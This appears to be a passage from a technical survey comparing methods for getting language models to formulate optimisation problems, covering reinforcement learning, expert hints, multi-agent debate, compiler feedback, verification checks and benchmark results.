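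SIRL replaces imitation with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem and the solver's result determines its reward. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, by Zhang and colleagues, including several of SIRL's authors, describes a later version of the method. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program runs them. An answer earns points for having the required format, running without an error, and returning the reference value.

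The method then scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If three of eight answers earn 1 and the others 0, the three score +1.29 and the other five −0.77. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, every score is zero and the rewards don't change the model.

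Training that rewards a correct final value doesn't need a correct formulation for each problem, so the training data is easier to produce. But like evaluation by answer matching, it can reward a wrong formulation. The workshop formulation without the limit on desks would earn the same reward as the complete one.

Lin and colleagues tested trained and general models on the same problems, with a 5% tolerance. They selected 100 hard problems from the OPT-Engine generator to make OPT-Principled.

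| Model | NL4Opt | ComplexLP | IndustryOR | OPT-Principled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORLM (8B) | 73.8 | 59.5 | 38.0 | 19.0 |
| SIRL (7B) | 94.8 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.8 | 45.0 | 48.0 | 32.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 54.1 | 51.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8 | 53.2 | 56.0 | 26.0 |

SIRL beats much larger models on the first two sets but loses on IndustryOR, even to a model of about the same size without its training. Part of its lead on NL4Opt probably comes from its reward, which trains it to print the optimal value. Many general models lose points there because they print the best plan instead.

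The OptiMind paper compares a larger SIRL model with Qwen3-32B, a model from the family SIRL was built on. With one answer per problem, SIRL scored lower on all three cleaned sets: 49.3% against 62.6% on IndustryOR, 63.8% against 66.7% on ComplexLP, and 60.5% against 62.8% on OptMATH. SIRL did much better on the survey's version of ComplexLP, so its training may have taught it one set of conventions along with some modelling skill.

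### Reminders and revisions

OptiMind's hints come from the model's own mistakes. The team had GPT-OSS-20B formulate the training problems, sorted the problems into OptMATH's 53 classes, and looked for errors that recurred within a class. For each error, an expert wrote a summary and a rule to prevent it, giving about 200 hints. In travelling-salesman problems, for example, the model often applied the constraints on each city's position to the starting city too, which makes every round trip infeasible. The hint is to fix the starting city's position and leave it out of those constraints.

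At test time, the model identifies the problem's class and then receives the hints for that class. It can also revise its program up to four times using the solver's output. The team also used the hints to clean its training data, then trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a first answer and two revisions for each problem. The table shows what each step added on the cleaned sets.

| GPT-OSS-20B | IndustryOR | ComplexLP | OptMATH |
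|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 66.2 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| With hints | 68.3 | 75.9 | 73.3 |
| With four revisions | 71.9 | 86.8 | 81.5 |
| With hints and revisions | 75.1 | 89.5 | 87.4 |
| After training, one answer | 72.0 | 85.4 | 75.7 |
| After training, with hints and revisions | 78.5 | 92.3 | 91.0 |

The remedies largely correct the same errors. On ComplexLP, four revisions added 22 points before training but only 4 afterwards. The eight-answer vote, which needs no training or expert hints, did about as well as hints and revisions together on both ComplexLP and IndustryOR.

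The content of the hints matters. On ComplexLP, the model's first answer was correct 70.0% of the time without hints, 72.6% with hints for randomly chosen classes and 83.8% with the right hints. After four revisions, the gap between no hints and the right hints had shrunk to about 3 percentage points.

OptiMind averages the reward over all attempts. The team also tried rewarding only the last one, which made the model better at correcting its answers but worse at getting them right the first time. On IndustryOR without hints, accuracy was higher after four revisions (79.8% against 75.9%) but lower on the first answer (64.7% against 72.0%).

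The gains were smaller on unfamiliar types of problem. On LogiOR, a set of 92 problems outside the 53 classes, training raised the first-answer score from 55.2% to 63.9%. With four revisions, the untrained model reached 66.3% and the trained one 68.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### Several models working together

OptiMUS divides the work among agents that manage the process, formulate the problem, write the program and evaluate the result. In Chain-of-Experts, a "conductor" calls on agents for terminology, modelling, programming and reflection. Both designs are based on the assumption that a language model fails because it has to do too much at once.

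Independent tests give that idea little support. In *VERISIMPL*, Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues (2026) ran the released OptiMUS code with GPT-4o, which raised the model's score on NL4Opt from 75.5% to 85.9% but lowered it on IndustryOR from 42.7% to 17.7%. Lin and colleagues found that, across eight sets, GPT-4o averaged 63.9% on its own, 58.9% inside OptiMUS and 61.3% inside Chain-of-Experts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, OptiMUS again trailed the plain model, by about 3 points. Both teams had competing systems of their own, but no obvious reason to favour the plain models.

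Lin and colleagues' system, Agora-Opt, from April 2026, has two teams built on different language models. Each team writes a formulation and a program and fixes the program if it crashes. If their optimal values disagree, each team reads the other's work and revises its own, for up to three rounds. If they still disagree, the system picks the team whose answer changed less in the last round. Both teams can also look up problems the system has solved before.

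With GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, Agora-Opt averaged 84.6%, compared with 63.9% and 67.9% for the two models alone. Debate accounts for only a small part of this gain. On ComplexLP, plain GPT-4o scored 54.1%. The GPT-4o team reached 79.3% with the stored solutions and no debate, and debating with the DeepSeek-V3 team raised the final score to 81.1%. Debate added 2 points over the better of the two teams on ComplexLP, 3 on IndustryOR and 7 on OPT-Principled.

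Stored solutions can supply a convention as well as a method. The paint problem leaves unclear whether the buyer must buy whole cans. Both teams retrieved the same three earlier problems, two of which used whole units and one of which allowed fractions. GPT-4o followed the two with whole units, while DeepSeek-V3 followed the one with fractions. In the first round of debate each team adopted the other's reading, so they still disagreed. They did not agree on whole cans until the third round.

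Debate starts only if the teams disagree, so it cannot correct a mistake they share. Of the 100 OPT-Principled problems, both teams began with a wrong answer on 34, and debate corrected 8 of these. When only one team was right at first, debate ended with the correct answer on 26 of 30 problems.

### What a solver or compiler can detect

A solver receives the formulation but not the description of the problem. It can report that a constraint has a syntax error, that no plan satisfies all the constraints, or that the profit has no upper limit, because these are properties of the formulation alone. If the formulation is consistent but represents a different problem, the solver finds the optimum of that other problem and reports success.

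In a ComplexLP problem from the OptiMind paper, seven warehouses hold 1,793 units and need 1,494, and the task is to move stock between them as cheaply as possible. The model's first formulation required each warehouse to end with exactly what it needed. No plan can do that, because 299 units would be left over. After the solver reported infeasibility, the model corrected "exactly" to "at least".

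The error in the paper's second example is harder to detect. A timber company buys wood each quarter and either sells it at once or stores it. In winter it buys at 410 yuan and sells at 425, a margin of 15 yuan. The model's formulation charged the 70-yuan storage fee even on wood sold in the same quarter, so every sale lost money and the best plan was to do nothing. The program ran normally, and the model found the mistake only because a profit of zero looked odd. If the fee had been 10 yuan, the same error would have left a winter margin of 5 yuan, and the profit would have been too low but still positive, so it would not have looked odd.

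Rossi and Prestwich studied feedback from a compiler, the program that translates a model file for the solver. In their system, SyntAGM, from January 2026, the language model writes in PyOPL, a new modelling language whose compiler gives instructions for fixing each error. Once a file compiles, a language model judges whether it matches the problem description. The table compares SyntAGM with a single answer from the same model. ChallengeOR combines cleaned ComplexOR and IndustryOR problems with 20 new problems about uncertainty.

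| Problems and model | Method | Correct | Did not compile | Failed when run | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt, GPT-OSS-20B | Single answer | 30.3 | 49.0 | 17.2 | 3.3 |
| | SyntAGM | 77.1 | 0.9 | 13.0 | 8.9 |
| ChallengeOR, GPT-5.4-mini | Single answer | 31.2 | 47.5 | 3.8 | 17.5 |
| | SyntAGM | 60.0 | 18.7 | 3.8 | 17.5 |
| ChallengeOR, GPT-5.3-Codex | Single answer | 52.5 | 35.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
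| | SyntAGM | 78.7 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 13.7 |

Compile errors fell steeply, while wrong answers stayed level or rose. Among the programs that ran, about 90% gave the right answer on NL4Opt with either method. With GPT-5.3-Codex the share fell from 88% to 85%, and it rose only with GPT-5.4-mini, from 64% to 77%. The repaired programs may be for harder problems, so keeping the share steady is some achievement. But most of the gain comes from getting programs to run, and compile errors were common partly because PyOPL was new to the models.

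With GPT-5.4-mini, the compiler's messages helped much only when they explained the fix. Without any of SyntAGM's aids, the model solved 10.0% of ChallengeOR problems. Adding the line number of each error raised this to 11.2%, and adding a full explanation raised it to 31.2%. With GPT-5.3-Codex, Chain-of-Experts matched SyntAGM's 78.7% but cost about five times as much per problem.

The judge does not reliably catch wrong formulations either. For an aircraft-landing problem, SyntAGM produced a file that forces the aircraft to land in the order the problem lists them. The file compiled, the judge approved it, and its total penalty of 0 matched the reference. The restriction had no effect on the penalty because all three aircraft could land at their target times in that order. If the first two aircraft swapped target times, the file would give a penalty of 30, while a free choice of order would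 give 0. In another run, a different language model judged that a fixed order did not match the description. The error is partly due to the description, which also says that the aircraft land "in a specific order".

### Checks against the description

VeriSimpl, which Abdul Rahman and colleagues presented in July 2026, checks a formulation against the problem description without a reference answer. The language model writes up to ten programs. For each constraint in a program, the solver produces a plan that satisfies it with room to spare, one that meets it exactly and one that breaks it. The language model then receives only the description and one of these plans, and labels the plan as allowed or not.

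In a timber problem like the one above, a wrong program limits the stock to 20 units instead of 200,000. The solver produces a plan with a stock of 21, which the program forbids, but the language model finds nothing in the description that rules it out. This disagreement counts against the program. The system also tests the objective by giving the language model the best plan with one value missing and having it fill in that value. It then runs the program that passes the most checks.

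Averaged over four sets, VeriSimpl raised GPT-4o's score from 56.6% to 65.5% and DeepSeek-R1's from 62.5% to 72.8%. Returning error messages to the model, without VeriSimpl's checks, raised the scores to 59.1% and 67.9%. Repairing crashes therefore accounts for less than a third of VeriSimpl's gain with GPT-4o and about half with R1.

Programs that pass every check are more likely to be correct, but few pass. On IndustryOR with GPT-4o, the published percentages imply that 12 of 96 programs passed every check. Ten of those 12 were correct, as were 34 of the other 84. A user could treat the 12 as fairly safe but would still have to check the rest.

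In one of the wrong programs that passed, both the program and the language model's answers relied on the same wrong idea of what "start time" meant in a shift schedule. The checks also start from the constraints in the program, so they do not test for a rule that the program omits. The workshop formulation without the limit on desks could fail the checks only if the solver happened to propose a plan with three desks.

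### Filling in a data file

If language models fail because constraints are hard to write, they should do better when they don't have to write any. Zhang, Su and colleagues tested this in *Not All Problems Are Best Modeled as MILP* (August 2026) with a system called OptiDSL. The language model picks a standard file format for the type of problem and fills it in. For a delivery problem, the file lists the vehicle's capacity, the distances and each customer's demand, and existing software supplies the constraints.

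The test has 44 types of problem with 100 instances each, all very small, and Gurobi solves every formulation. OptiDSL and Chain-of-Experts both used DeepSeek-V3.2. On basic delivery problems, 94% of the programs from Chain-of-Experts ran but only 46% found the optimum, while 93% of those from OptiDSL found it. On knapsack problems, Chain-of-Experts found the optimum 70% of the time and OptiDSL 95%. For deliveries with open-ended routes, return loads and a limit on route length, the figures were 2% and 51%.

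The team argues that a MILP for vehicle routing needs exponentially many constraints. One formulation does, but the paper's own example uses a compact one, and with five customers even the exponential formulation has few constraints. A simpler explanation is that the constraints are easy to get wrong, and a file format removes the need to write them. Even so, the 51% result shows that a model can misread a problem when it only has to fill in fields. The comparison does not include DeepSeek-V3.2 writing MILPs on its own, so some of the gap may come from Chain-of-Experts. On 29 suitable problems from ComplexLP, OptiDSL solved 26 and Chain-of-Experts solved 22.

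A file format works only if it has a field for every rule. A depot that follows the standard rules would benefit, but one that also has a rule that two particular drivers can never work on the same day would need a new field and software that can process it.

### Stronger models and harder problems

The OptiMind hints and revisions help weaker models more. The table shows accuracy with one answer and then with expert hints and four revisions.

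| Model | IndustryOR | ComplexLP | OptMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.6 → 65.1 | 41.9 → 85.9 | 44.7 → 73.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66.2 → 75.1 | 65.0 → 89.5 | 66.7 → 87.4 |
| o4-mini | 72.4 → 80.3 | 76.0 → 91.7 | 69.9 → 86.1 |
| GPT-5 | 82.7 → 85.2 | 87.9 → 93.4 | 81.8 → 90.4 |

GPT-5's smaller gain is partly unavoidable, since it has fewer errors left to fix. But on IndustryOR the remedies also removed a smaller share of the errors, 14% for GPT-5 against 43% for Qwen3.5-9B. The errors that remain in a strong model therefore seem to be ones that reminders and solver output do not fix. VeriSimpl is an exception, since it helped R1 slightly more than GPT-4o, though both models are older than GPT-5.

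Hints can also harm a strong model. Besides the expert hints, the OptiMind team tested hints that a language model wrote from GPT-OSS-20B's mistakes. With these, GPT-5's first-answer score on IndustryOR fell from 82.7% to 65.7%.

Gains on textbook sets have carried over poorly to industrial problems. ORLM, OptMATH's trained model and SIRL solved between 0.6% and 5.5% of MIPLIB-NL, far less than general models. *OPTSKILLS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did better by leaving the language model unchanged and giving it written procedures, which the system had distilled from 300 OptMATH training problems. The system solved 26.9% of MIPLIB-NL, compared with 22.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning. These percentages fit 60 of 223 problems and 47 of 210, so they may come from slightly different sets.

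Training can carry over if it includes the right kind of problem. The later version of SIRL's method moved the data of some training problems into separate files, as in MIPLIB-NL, and rewarded correct answers for using a range of methods, including special algorithms and heuristic searches as well as formulations for a solver. The resulting 32-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both on average and on industrial-scale tasks. Because the model may choose a method without a formulation, it has improved at solving problems but not necessarily at formulating them.

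### Differential equations

All of these trials concern optimisation. The remedies covered earlier for differential equations were training on ODE-1000 and letting agents compare a simulation with recordings of a real or simulated device. The training helped the weakest models mainly by teaching them to write code that runs.

Solver output is less useful for checking differential equations. A wrong constraint sometimes makes a linear program infeasible, but solve_ivp will compute a solution to almost any equation, including one that wrongly assumes the salt tank's volume is constant. A better check is to compare the solution with a fact from the problem that the program has not used. In the village problem, a program that treats the 20% loss over three years as a rate of 6.67% a year predicts 8,187 people after three years, instead of the 8,000 given in the problem.
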